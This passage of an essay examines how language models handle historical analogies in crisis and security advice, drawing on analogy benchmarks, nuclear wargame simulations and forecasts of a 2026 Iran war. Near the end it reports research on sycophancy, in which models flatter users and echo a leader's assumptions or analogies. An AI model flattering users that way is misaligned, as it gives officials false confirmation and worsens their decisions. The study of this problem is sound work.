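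The researchers also checked which words in two stories the model represented most similarly. In one pair with a sound parallel, "water" lined up with "air" and "house" with "lungs". When the model answered correctly, the source story lined up better with the true match than with the lookalike. When it answered wrongly, the source story lined up better with the lookalike in most layers. This pattern resembles surface matching in people, but it doesn't show that the misalignment caused the wrong answers.

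Tests with shorter analogies revealed another difficulty. To complete "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", a model has to identify the relation (author of) and then apply it to the second book. Lee and colleagues copied a model's internal numbers for the second item, here Jane Austen, into the position of the word "as". In the most responsive model, this corrected 38% of the errors that an earlier fix had left. Models can therefore identify a relation and still fail to apply it, whereas people mostly find applying it easy once they have identified it. A model might likewise contain the facts that rule out an analogy with Korea and still recommend a policy based on that analogy, but nobody has tested this.

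A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. The probe can also pick up something irrelevant. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, looked for parallel phrases in the sermons of Augustine. A probe of a small Llama model scored 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.18 when they asked the model. But a method that used only the distance between the phrases scored 0.98, so the probe may largely have been detecting nearness.

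### Results from newer models

Recent tests often use a collection of short stories that people hired online wrote to illustrate proverbs. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models lists of the events in these stories and had them choose which of two candidates was analogous to a source story. Guessing would give 50%. When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step, it was right 79% of the time if the sound parallel also looked like the source story, and 42% of the time if it did not. Without the reasoning, it scored 52% in both cases.

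Written reasoning raised the model's scores on the easy cases and lowered them on the hard ones, as if the model had found better arguments for whichever story looked similar. The other model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, scored about 75% on the easy cases and 41% on the hard ones whether or not it reasoned first. Both models are far smaller than those an official would probably consult.

The best evidence on large recent models comes from McGovern and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on stories from the same collection. They had found questions with only two candidates too easy, so they had the models score 20 at a time from 0 to 10. The 20 included sound parallels that looked like the source story, sound parallels that did not, and lookalikes with a different lesson. Both models scored the sound candidate higher in about 89% of pairs of one sound and one unsound candidate. Two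 small Llama models did so in 49% and 45% of pairs, no better than guessing. On a stricter measure, which reaches 1 only if every sound parallel ranks above every unsound one, the large models scored 0.82 and the small ones 0.35.

That is a big improvement on choosing the lookalike in 12 of 16 sets, but the two tests differ too much to measure progress. McGovern and colleagues compared large models with small ones, but did not report how many of the remaining errors involved lookalikes and had no human scores on the same task. The stories come from a dataset published in 2022, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Other evidence on models of this generation is scarce. Donvito and Lieto (2026) state in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* that no systematic assessment of analogy and metaphor was available for systems as recent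 as GPT-5.2.

Irrelevant material in the prompt may be a more persistent problem. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) had people and models work out rules linking words to symbols. For example, if "square" goes with three capital Cs, "rectangle" with three small ones, and "circle" with two capital Cs, then "oval" should go with two small ones. The best models matched people in several versions of the task. But models were more sensitive than people to the order of the examples, and had trouble when the examples included an irrelevant one, such as "pillow" with unrelated letters.

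Longer reasoning does not necessarily help a model tell a sound parallel from a superficial one. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on questions accompanied by useless documents. The more closely the documents resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they became. The paper attributes the extra reasoning to models mistaking similar material for useful information. The test did not use analogy questions, but a briefing full of documents about an earlier war with the same country over a different issue could mislead a model in the same way.

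### From stories to crises

Of the human errors described earlier, surface matching is the one that laboratory tests show most clearly in models. It appears in the rankings by Combs and colleagues, in the below-chance scores of small models, and in the internal alignments that Lee and colleagues measured. But it seems to be much weaker in the large models of late 2025. If an official gives one of these models a list of precedents with their causes clearly described, and asks which has the most similar causes, the official has some reason to expect a sensible ranking.

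The evidence about ignored differences is less direct. A model that picks the lookalike has overlooked a difference in causes, so in that sense the same tests cover both errors. But Johnson made a different error, keeping the Korean analogy even after Ball had listed its flaws. To test for that, researchers would have to give a model an analogy, supply the objections, and see whether its advice changed. None of these experiments did this, so it is unknown whether newer models respond better to such objections.

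Causes are also much easier to see in laboratory stories than in a real crisis. The stories in the proverb collection average about 66 tokens, and each has a single lesson. The story about Cindy states why she wanted the records. In Zerdia's case, nobody knows whether Gagrach wants the computers or the whole country, and the answer determines which precedent is the structural match. Bundy and Ball likewise disagreed about why France had lost in Vietnam, and a model that scored perfectly on the stories would still have had to determine which of them was right.

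## What crisis simulations show, and what they leave unmeasured

In a crisis simulation, a model reads about a confrontation between states and decides what one of them should do next. This is much closer to security advice than choosing between two stories about Cindy's records. Yet no published study appears to have counted or classified the historical cases that models cite in security advice, so nobody can currently say how often a model mentions Munich when asked about a new crisis. A less visible report may include such a count, but the best-known simulations measured other things, mainly which actions the models chose.

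### What would count as evidence

Text from a simulation can sound historical without containing a historical analogy. Suppose a model playing Zerdia's government refuses to sell computers to Gagrach. If the stated reason is that a sale would repeat the mistake of Munich, the response names a past case and draws a lesson from it. If the stated reason is that a sale would damage Zerdia's credibility, the response uses an idea that Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling developed, perhaps without reference to any particular event. Even naming Schelling would be citing a theorist, not a precedent. A refusal with no stated reason is equally consistent with the Munich analogy, Schelling's ideas and ordinary caution.

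Only the sentence about Munich is direct evidence of a spontaneous analogy. The published simulations contain many statements about credibility and refusals to concede, so readers can easily infer a Munich analogy where none was made.

### Simulations that scored the chosen action

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, had five models run eight imaginary countries through a two-week crisis. As Elbaum and Panter describe it, the countries chose from 27 set options, ranging from negotiation to starting a war, and every model escalated at first. According to Stanford HAI, the most escalatory and least predictable model was the only one without training on human feedback. Rivera and colleagues collected the models' stated reasons and noted arguments for deterrence and for striking first, but they did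 not count references to past events. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) later adapted the design to measure legal risk, moral harm and regional bias.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. In the paper's first version, 107 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in which a new automatic weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. In some versions of the simulation, the model also wrote an imagined discussion among the players. A human adviser might well bring up Pearl Harbor in such a discussion, but the study compared the actions that models and experts chose.

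The benchmark that CSIS built with the company Scale AI is larger but gives models even less room to mention history, because they choose from set answers and the benchmark scores the choice. Its first version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), used 400 expert-written scenarios covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, reports results for eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

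One of its results could be related to history. CSIS reports that all eight models recommended more escalatory responses for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. A model might do this because its training text describes so many American interventions. It would then be following a general pattern in how Washington behaves rather than comparing one crisis with another. It might also be drawing on a particular war. The models' set answers include no reasoning that could distinguish these possibilities.

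### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded far more of what models write. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models wrote about 780,000 words, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis.

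Payne found that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Payne also recorded who won, how accurately the models predicted each other and how often their actions matched their announcements.

Some of Payne's measures count how often a model mentions an idea. On average, Claude referred to credibility 9.2 times per game, Gemini 6.8 times and GPT-5.2 4.1 times. Payne did not count references to past events, although the same method would have worked.

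In the statements Payne quotes, the models never name a past event. Cuba, the First World War and Richard Nixon appear only in Payne's own commentary. The models do use terms from strategic theory. Claude wrote of managing "the escalation ladder", a metaphor from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, and of a "classic security dilemma spiral", in which each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for preparations to attack. Claude names no theorist in either quotation, and it may have picked up the ladder metaphor from the game's instructions, which mentioned an "action rung", rather than from its training.

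The closest thing to a historical reference is the word "madman". After accidents in the game had made their moves more extreme than intended, both GPT-5.2 and Gemini wrote of exploiting a "madman" reputation. The phrase recalls Nixon, who hoped North Vietnam would believe he might do anything to end the war. But neither model mentioned Nixon, described how his policy turned out or compared the two situations. Anyone counting analogies would have to decide in advance how to count such phrases. Recording them separately would be sensible, because the term started with Nixon but has since come into general use.

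The quotations are weak evidence that models rarely cite past cases. Payne chose them to illustrate theories of strategy, so a remark about Munich could easily have been left out. The models also had less reason to make such remarks because they were playing leaders of fictional states, whose histories don't include the events of 1938. A model has much more reason to mention real events when an official asks it for advice about Taiwan or Ukraine.

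Payne has put the code and results online, so researchers could search the models' reasoning for references to Cuba, Munich and 1914. Nobody appears to have published such a search. The results could be compared with the discussions of Kennedy's advisers, who raised Pearl Harbor in a record a third as long as the models' reasoning. The comparison would be rough, because the advisers were discussing a real crisis in a world where Pearl Harbor had happened.

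### A thinly disguised Cold War

Payne modelled the fictional states on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. President Alpha is young, charismatic and Harvard-educated, and has had early setbacks in foreign policy. Premier Beta rose from humble origins, combines "peasant wisdom" with ideology and likes dramatic gestures. Many readers would recognise Kennedy and Khrushchev, and so might a model. GPT-5 often identified the disguised events in Ahuja and colleagues' stories, even without being told to look for them.

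Payne gives two main replies to the objection that these profiles led the models to imitate the Cold War. Each model played both sides in much the same style, and the three models behaved very differently from one another when given the same profiles. Some games also reached all-out nuclear war within four or five turns, which Payne says no Cold War analogy would predict.

These replies make it unlikely that the profiles alone determined the results, but they don't rule out the influence of analogies. Two models could both think of the Cuban missile crisis and draw opposite lessons from it, as commentators have. Acting on an analogy also doesn't have to mean repeating what happened, since people who invoke Munich usually want to do the opposite of what Chamberlain did. A game that ends nothing like the real Cold War may therefore have involved either a lot of reasoning from it or none at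 all.

### Eleven kinds of argument, none of them precedent

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, came closest to classifying the reasons models give. They used four exercises that students at American universities had already played. The exercises covered the Middle East, US-China rivalry over Taiwan, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the same briefings and menus of actions. In each round, a model chose one economic, one security and one political action for each country or organisation, and explained each choice.

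Depending on the model, 25% to 54% of the choices matched the students' in the first round, and 16% to 33% in the second. The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o, sort the explanations by type of argument, giving each one or two main labels from a list of 11 and up to four secondary ones. "Strategic stability and de-escalation" accounted for 34% to 38% of the main labels, economic arguments for 17% to 21%, and cooperation with other countries for 12% to 16%.

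The list has no label for historical precedent. If a model had written that giving way over Greenland would be another Munich, GPT-4o would probably have labeled the explanation as stability or reputation. The published totals therefore don't show how often the models cited Munich.

The labels also cannot show which lesson a model was following, because the definition of "strategic stability and de-escalation" covers both deterrence and restraint. An argument for standing firm now to prevent a larger war, the usual lesson of Munich, would get the same label as an argument for leaving the other side a way out, the revised lesson of Cuba. This makes it harder to interpret the paper's conclusion that models reason in a cooperative, risk-averse way, since the most common label includes arguments for threatening an opponent.

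The study also lists words typical of each model, such as "NATO" for Claude and "Greenland" for Qwen. None of the examples it discusses is a past crisis. But the study lists a word only if it is among the 50 most characteristic words of exactly one model, so the method would have excluded "Munich" if several models had relied heavily on it.

The models wrote their explanations freely and weren't asked for parallels, so the explanations could contain spontaneous analogies. But most were too short to leave much room for them. Claude's averaged about 100 words, while Gemini's and Mistral's ran only 20 to 25. The prompt also listed past incidents involving the countries in the exercise, so a model that mentioned one might simply be using its briefing. Researchers recoding the explanations would have to separate these supplied incidents from cases the model remembered.

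The paper also does not break down the students' arguments, so even a full count of the models' analogies would not show whether models rely on history more than people do in the same exercise.

### Why escalation is no proof of a Munich analogy

In Payne's simulations, the models' reasons for refusing every concession may have come from the game's instructions rather than from Munich. Their refusals fit the usual lesson of 1938, and some of their reasons resemble Johnson's note about Vietnam and Thailand. But when Claude, playing the leader of a declining power, wrote that appearing weak would encourage challenges around the world, its instructions already contained almost the same words. Several of the other reasons Payne quotes match the instructions just as closely.

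| What the model wrote | What the game had told it |
|---|---|
| Claude: weakness would "signal terminal decline and invite challenges worldwide" | Defeat "would signal terminal decline", and backing down triggers challenges globally |
| Gemini: "The window for preemptive action is closing" | "The window for preemptive action is closing rapidly" |
| Claude, as Premier Beta: "My unpredictable reputation" will keep the opponent guessing | Premier Beta is unpredictable |
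| GPT-5.2: failing to respond would leave it vulnerable to "coup dynamics" | The opponent is preparing a coup attempt |

Payne reports that in every game about a rising power, models reasoned about a brief window of opportunity, as theories of such rivalries predict. In one of those games, Claude attributed the idea to its briefing, writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Repeating the briefing may be a sensible way to reason about the situation, but it doesn't show that the model remembers a similar one.

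The rules also rewarded escalation. Territory moved towards the side that took the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead ended the game. A player could learn from earlier turns, without drawing on history, that restraint lost territory.

To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a model's choice at nuclear levels with a more extreme one, and recorded the replacement as the model's action. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, so the recorded outcome is a poor basis for inferring its reasoning.

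Deadlines made a large difference too. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The usual lesson of Munich applies with or without a deadline, so a fixed attachment to Munich cannot explain the change. (The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not deserve all the credit.)

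The assigned role also affects how models behave. Elbaum and Panter cite a finding that models acted most aggressively when they played the United States. The models could have been drawing on American history, on a stereotype, or on the fact that the United States has more military options than most countries.

But the models' choices evidently depended on the models themselves as well as on their instructions. One of Payne's scenarios told the models that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game with this scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. In another game with the same scenario, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, pointing out that the intelligence behind the warning was of only moderate confidence. These results don't show whether the models drew on any historical cases.

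### Three explanations for the same escalation

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Models played Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute, and they set their own aims and described their moves freely. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Heavy nuclear use began only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

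League and Dawson suggest that a game's objective, rather than the model's character, may cause the escalation. Payne places more weight on the models themselves, while Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the strategic literature in the training text. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say their results cannot show which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, because it allowed free moves instead of offering a menu and, at first, set no goals.

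One proposed way to separate these causes is to run a single version of one model through one scenario a few hundred times. The runs would vary in whether the model chooses its moves from a menu or describes its own, and in whether it receives a goal or sets one itself. If escalation varied with the goals, earlier studies would have measured the design of their games more than the models.

The proposed experiment would measure analogies only if someone also coded the text for them. But it implies that escalation may not be a sign of bad historical reasoning. An official who asks a model how to resolve a dispute "on our terms" may get aggressive advice because of those three words. If the model also mentions Munich, the official could easily blame the analogy for advice that the request had produced.

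### Replaying a famous event

League and Dawson also report the most suggestive result about famous cases, though they give it only one sentence. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. League and Dawson interpret this as reciting history instead of reasoning about the position on the board.

The model playing France repeated the event that its role and the date called for. It did not compare 1812 with another situation, so this was not an analogy. The number of games played was also not reported. Still, a well-known story overrode the facts in front of the model, and that could happen with analogies too. A model advising on a naval blockade might follow the familiar course of the Cuban missile crisis even after an official had explained that this opponent could not back down.

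In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a model played out a simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis, and 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. The paper says that the model also mirrored the reasoning of such a game. However, a model trained on accounts of the crisis could reproduce its ending without much reasoning, so the result alone cannot show how much this model reasoned.

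The model was given the Cuban crisis as its task, so the game also doesn't show whether it would have thought of Cuba unprompted. To learn how much models depend on the historical record, League and Dawson suggest starting with an accurate scenario and changing it step by step until the model stops following what really happened.

### Reasons that may not explain the choice

If someone searched Payne's transcripts and found a model citing Munich just before it refused a concession, this would show that the model had produced the analogy, but not that the analogy had changed its choice. Historians have the same difficulty with Lodge's remark about Munich.

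Payne tried to reduce the problem by having models write their assessments and predictions before choosing an action. That text was then part of the model's input when it chose, so it could influence the choice. The final rationale is weaker evidence because the model produced it in the same step as the decision.

Some evidence suggests that the models' reasoning affected their moves. Claude's explanation was that threatening an enemy's cities would show resolve "without actually using strategic weapons". In 10 of its 14 games, it made that threat and went no further, and it never chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's games provide evidence against such an effect. In open-ended games, its reasoning often identified that its position was getting worse, but it continued with the restraint that was losing it the game.

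Solopova and colleagues' results show another way in which reasons can be a poor guide to actions. All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but over the whole exercise they mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, economics and cooperation. The paper doesn't break down the arguments by round, so the explanations may also have become harsher. But a reader who saw only the overall summary of the arguments would not have guessed that the actions were becoming more severe.

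An unmentioned case can also affect advice. Incidental details could push a model towards force, as they did Gilovich's students, even if its explanation names no war. Counting the cases that models name could therefore miss some that influence their advice and include others that make no difference.

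## Models following a real war, and AI in the hands of officials

A model following a real war can cite any past event, unlike the invented leaders in Payne's games. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* followed five models through the opening of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, after the models' training had ended. The researchers chose 11 moments, from the eve of the first strikes to Iran's apology to its neighbours on 6 March, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which events they remembered most vividly.

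At each moment, the models received news from 12 international outlets, including Reuters, Al Jazeera and Fox News, and were meant to see nothing published later. The number of articles grew from 158 to 1,787, and the oldest were dropped once the text became too long. The researchers could check the answers to 42 questions, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. They also asked five open questions at every moment, such as how the war would end. Each model answered each question once, for a total of 485 answers.

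Nobody asked the models for historical parallels, so any that appeared were spontaneous. But the models were forecasting events rather than advising a government, so their answers only resemble security advice.

### The precedents in the answers

The paper prints one complete answer from each of the five models to the question of whether Iran would retaliate for the strikes of 28 February. All five answers mention the war of June 2025, in which Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days and Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. None mentions Munich, Cuba or Vietnam, and neither do the shorter excerpts in the rest of the paper. The 1930s appear only in the introduction, where the researchers ask whether anyone could have foreseen the Second World War.

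Only some of the models reasoned from the earlier war by analogy. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 treated it as a precedent, reasoning that Iran had hit back in 2025 even though it was weak and so would do so again. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash mentioned the war as a cause of Iran's present weakness, which is background rather than analogy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 brought up the precedent to reject it, arguing that Iran had held back in 2025 for fear of total war and had lost that fear by surviving.

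The June 2025 conflict was an apt analogy because it involved the same countries and the same nuclear dispute less than nine months earlier. It correctly suggested that Iran would retaliate, but it was a poor guide to the scale of the retaliation. GPT-5.4 predicted a "measured, layered" response and rated a full closure of the Strait of Hormuz as less likely. Within days, Iran had struck targets across the Gulf and shipping through the strait had largely stopped.

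Claude's other references were weaker. It compared the American build-up with the force assembled for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but only in size, and drew no lesson from it. It also raised a "Venezuela Model", saying that some Iranian officials had studied how Nicolás Maduro's Venezuela survived American pressure by making some concessions. But American forces had seized Maduro that January, although his government stayed in power under his deputy. A regime might learn from this case how to outlast its leader, but the case is an odd basis for Claude's suggestion that Iran could retaliate symbolically and then signal that it wanted talks.

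The researchers credit the models with an "apparent resistance to historical bias" because several of them did not assume that 2026 would go like 2025. But Claude may have simply taken this distinction from the news it had been given. Its full answer attributes the point about Iran's lost fear to an article in that material from the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, whose commentator had already compared the two wars and found the important difference. Claude did use a good objection from its briefing, which Johnson failed to do with Ball's memoranda, but this doesn't show that a model would have found the objection by itself.

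The same answer casts doubt on how strictly the study controlled what the models knew. The question was set at the time of the first strikes on 28 February. Yet Claude wrote that Mojtaba Khamenei had already succeeded his father as supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March, and that Iran had fired on American bases in five countries. Later news had probably got into the articles, perhaps because outlets updated their pages without changing the date. Claude had apparently read that Iran had retaliated when it put the chance of retaliation at 95%, the highest estimate of the five models.

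These answers don't show that models lack a habit of citing famous cases, because the prompt told them to base their analysis on the news supplied, which was full of references to June 2025. Qwen's answer includes its working, which contains the instruction to "stick strictly to the provided text". A model following that rule would leave out Munich even if it would otherwise have cited it. An official who types two sentences about a crisis gives the model much less to work from, so the answer depends more on what the model learned in training.

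The printed question also favoured a recent precedent, because anyone wondering whether Iran will retaliate will naturally look at what Iran did last time. A question about whether the war would spread across the world, which each model answered 11 times, seems likelier to bring up 1914. The researchers have released all the answers, but the paper gives no count of the past events mentioned in them.

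### When more history might have helped

The study scored the checkable forecasts by taking the average gap between the probability a model assigned and what happened, and subtracting it from 1. A model that always assigned a probability of 50% would score 0.5. The five models averaged 0.72. They did best on questions about the war's economic effects, at 0.79. They scored 0.67 on questions about the war's spread to other countries, and the same on questions about political signals and leadership.

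One of the worst results came on a question where precedents would have helped. The question, set after damage to the Natanz nuclear site, was whether Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments. The models scored 0.18, meaning they gave an average probability of about 82% to a withdrawal that had not happened when the researchers stopped checking in March. Gemini's stated reason was that a regime under attack would see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a liability.

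The record of other states makes that less plausible. Iraq stayed in the treaty after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, as did Syria after a similar attack in 2007. Iran itself stayed in after the June 2025 strikes. North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal. These cases don't settle the matter, since none of those governments faced a campaign to overthrow it at the time, but they are a reason to start with an estimate well below 82%. The answers quoted on this question mention none of them. If that is typical, the models used too little history here, which is a different problem from defaulting to the Munich analogy.

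### From a quick deal to a long conflict

Before the first strikes, all the models predicted a fairly quick and clean settlement. GPT-5.4 rated a narrow nuclear agreement brokered by Oman, followed by technical talks in Vienna, as the most likely outcome. Once the bombing started, the models predicted it would force Iran to negotiate. By early March, they predicted the war would stop when both sides and the world economy could no longer bear it. On 6 March, they forecast a messy, unwritten ceasefire with no lasting settlement for months or years.

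The researchers summarised the timelines after reading all the answers:

| Model | 27–28 February | 1–3 March | 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Fighting eases in 1–4 weeks, interim deal in 1–3 months | Informal pause in 1–3 weeks, fragile stability in 1–3 months | First real easing in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ceasefire framework in 2–8 weeks | Pause from exhaustion in 3–8 weeks, early talks in 3–6 months | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks |
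| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Decisive period of 2–4 weeks, transfer of power in 1–3 months | Heavy combat ends in 4–8 weeks | Heavy pressure for 4–8 weeks, fighting stops in 3–6 months |
| Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | Fighting eases in 2–6 weeks | Pause and negotiated easing in 4–8 weeks | Fighting eases in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict |

The kind of ending the models predicted changed most, from a deal to exhaustion, while the predicted dates moved less. GPT-5.4 still predicted that the fighting would ease within about a month, as it had at the start.

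The study doesn't test whether the early optimism came from the precedent of the 12-day war in June 2025, which had ended quickly. The news before the strikes also included reports of progress in the Geneva talks, and GPT-5.4 cited those reports. The later pessimism could likewise have come directly from the news. Testing whether a precedent was responsible would require removing the references to June 2025 from the articles and asking the models again.

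One war, with a single answer to each question, can show that models are able to discuss a major crisis without mentioning the most famous cases, but not how often they do so. This war also had an unusually obvious predecessor. A dispute between two countries that had never fought each other would be a harder test, because models would have no such predecessor to cite instead of Munich or Cuba.

### What officials are known to use

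Much of the public record on military AI concerns tools for analysis and targeting. LawAI, a legal research institute, says Project Maven, the US Defense Department's video analysis programme, lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO declared its own Maven Smart System fully operational in August 2026. About 550 people had used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, where exercises tested whether it helped headquarters understand situations more clearly and decide faster.

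A system that helps a headquarters see what is happening has no obvious need for historical analogies such as Munich. The US Defense Department's priorities for AI also include "decision support" and "operational planning", according to the same article. Those terms are broad enough to cover anything from moving fuel to comparing responses to an ultimatum.

Far less is public about policy advice. Elbaum and Panter report that US national security bodies have begun using language models, but no government appears to have published the questions its officials ask about a crisis, or the answers. The clearest first-hand account from a national leader comes from Ulf Kristersson, who told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025, when he was Sweden's prime minister, that he often used chatbots for a second opinion, for example by asking what others had done. He was not describing a crisis,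 and his spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots. Asking what others have done is a request for precedents, so at least one head of government has asked chatbots for something close to historical analogies.

Other accounts describe what officials might do. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* imagines an official asking for a summary of a complex policy area, and notes that the chatbot's summary will leave things out. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, expects that there will eventually be a "Presidential Model" for the president's own use, and argues that a president without one would fall behind chief executives and the president's own subordinates.

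The *Lawfare* article uses the Cuban missile crisis to argue that AI would have improved the intelligence reaching Kennedy and might have predicted Soviet actions better. The first claim is believable, since the CIA badly underestimated how many Soviet troops were in Cuba, and a better count would have given Kennedy a clearer idea of how dangerous an invasion would be. The second is more doubtful, because political signals were among the things the models following the Iran war handled worst. Neither claim addresses whether a model would have steered Kennedy towards the Munich analogy or the 1914 one.

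### When the leader supplies the analogy

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". The warning is about assumptions in general, but an AI could easily repeat a leader's historical analogy in the same way.

Suppose Zerdia's president types that Gagrach's demand for computers is another Munich, and asks how to respond. The president has already retrieved the analogy, so the model can go straight to mapping it. The computers become Czechoslovakia's border defences, and Gagrach's promise becomes Hitler's. Spellman and Holyoak found that people make such mappings consistent quite easily, and a fluent model can do it in seconds. The answer adds dates, names and an orderly argument. An aide who reads it without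 seeing the prompt will think the model arrived at the Munich comparison independently, when it came from the president.

Even if the president doesn't name the case, a one-sided description can change which parallel a model offers, as in Li and colleagues' Capitol example.

Measurements of sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with or flatter users, provide some evidence for this. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, summarises a 2026 study in *Science*, which found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more than people did. The agreeable answers made users surer of themselves and less willing to settle conflicts, yet participants rated those answers more highly and trusted the models more. TechFeed also reports that rewriting a prompt can change sycophancy by 24 points.

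The likely cause is the preference training described earlier. Developers can record whether a user liked an answer much more easily than whether the advice turned out well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too agreeable, and said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

Leaders may be especially exposed to flattery from chatbots. TechTarget, a trade publication, observes that business executives' employees often keep concerns to themselves, so a chatbot can look like a way around their flattery. But a prompt such as "explain why divestment is correct" already contains the answer, and so would a prompt to explain why standing firm against Gagrach is correct. *The Agreement Trap* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2025) describes giving an assistant three options for a tricky decision and getting enthusiastic agreement with every one. Such agreement is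 uninformative, much like GPT-4's claim, in nearly every run, to have used both stories.

None of this evidence measures how models respond to a user's historical analogy. A model that approves of what a user did may still not accept that 1938 explains a missile attack, because it may be more willing to correct a claim about history than to criticise the person it is talking to. The closest evidence on history, from Ortu and colleagues, concerns prompts that explicitly asked for a slanted account. A model should also agree when an analogy is sound, so the useful measure is how often it endorses a bad one. Nobody appears to have measured that in security advice.

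### Whether the official will believe it

An echoed analogy does harm only if the reader gives it weight. The main experiment on this in a security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system, and looked at who relied too much on the AI.

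How much people relied on AI depended on how much they knew about it. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves, and whether the system was described as highly competent.

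If officials behave the same way, the ones to worry about are those who have used a chatbot for a few months and found it impressive. But they may not, because the participants were members of the public, and whether an aircraft is friendly has a definite answer. An official can't look up whether an analogy between Gagrach and Nazi Germany holds. That might make officials more cautious about a model's analogy than about its aircraft identification, or it might keep them from discovering their mistake. The experiment didn't test which of these would happen.

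Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify people's blind spots in a crisis while flooding them with information. A leader with 40 pages of analysis and an hour to decide may well stick with the one historical comparison that already makes sense to them.

### More history than a busy official can read

AI could also help officials consider a wider range of historical cases. Military Strategy Magazine lists accumulating historical analogies among the tasks that once required expertise, institutions and above all time, and that AI now makes much quicker. The Strategist suggests that officials reuse the same few cases because they are too busy to learn others. If so, quick access to other cases would address the cause directly. A minister in 1956 with a language model could have asked about earlier nationalisations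 and had an account of Abadan within a minute.

But the minister would have had to ask. The magazine also distinguishes intelligence, meaning gathering information and reasoning from it, from judgement, which it expects to matter more as intelligence becomes plentiful. Applied to analogies, this means AI could help a lot with neglected cases but much less with an attachment to the wrong one. Carter's officials, for example, sent the helicopters despite having plenty of precedents.

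The historian John Lewis Gaddis has taught grand strategy for decades and once advised President George W. Bush. In *AI and the Historian* (Adamantidi, 2026), an interview for a Yale student magazine, he calls AI "close to being a revolution" and compares it to steam and electricity. This is praise for the technology's importance, and it would be a stretch to read it as a claim that leaders will reason better about the past. He also describes his own knowledge of AI as fairly superficial and credits his students for it.

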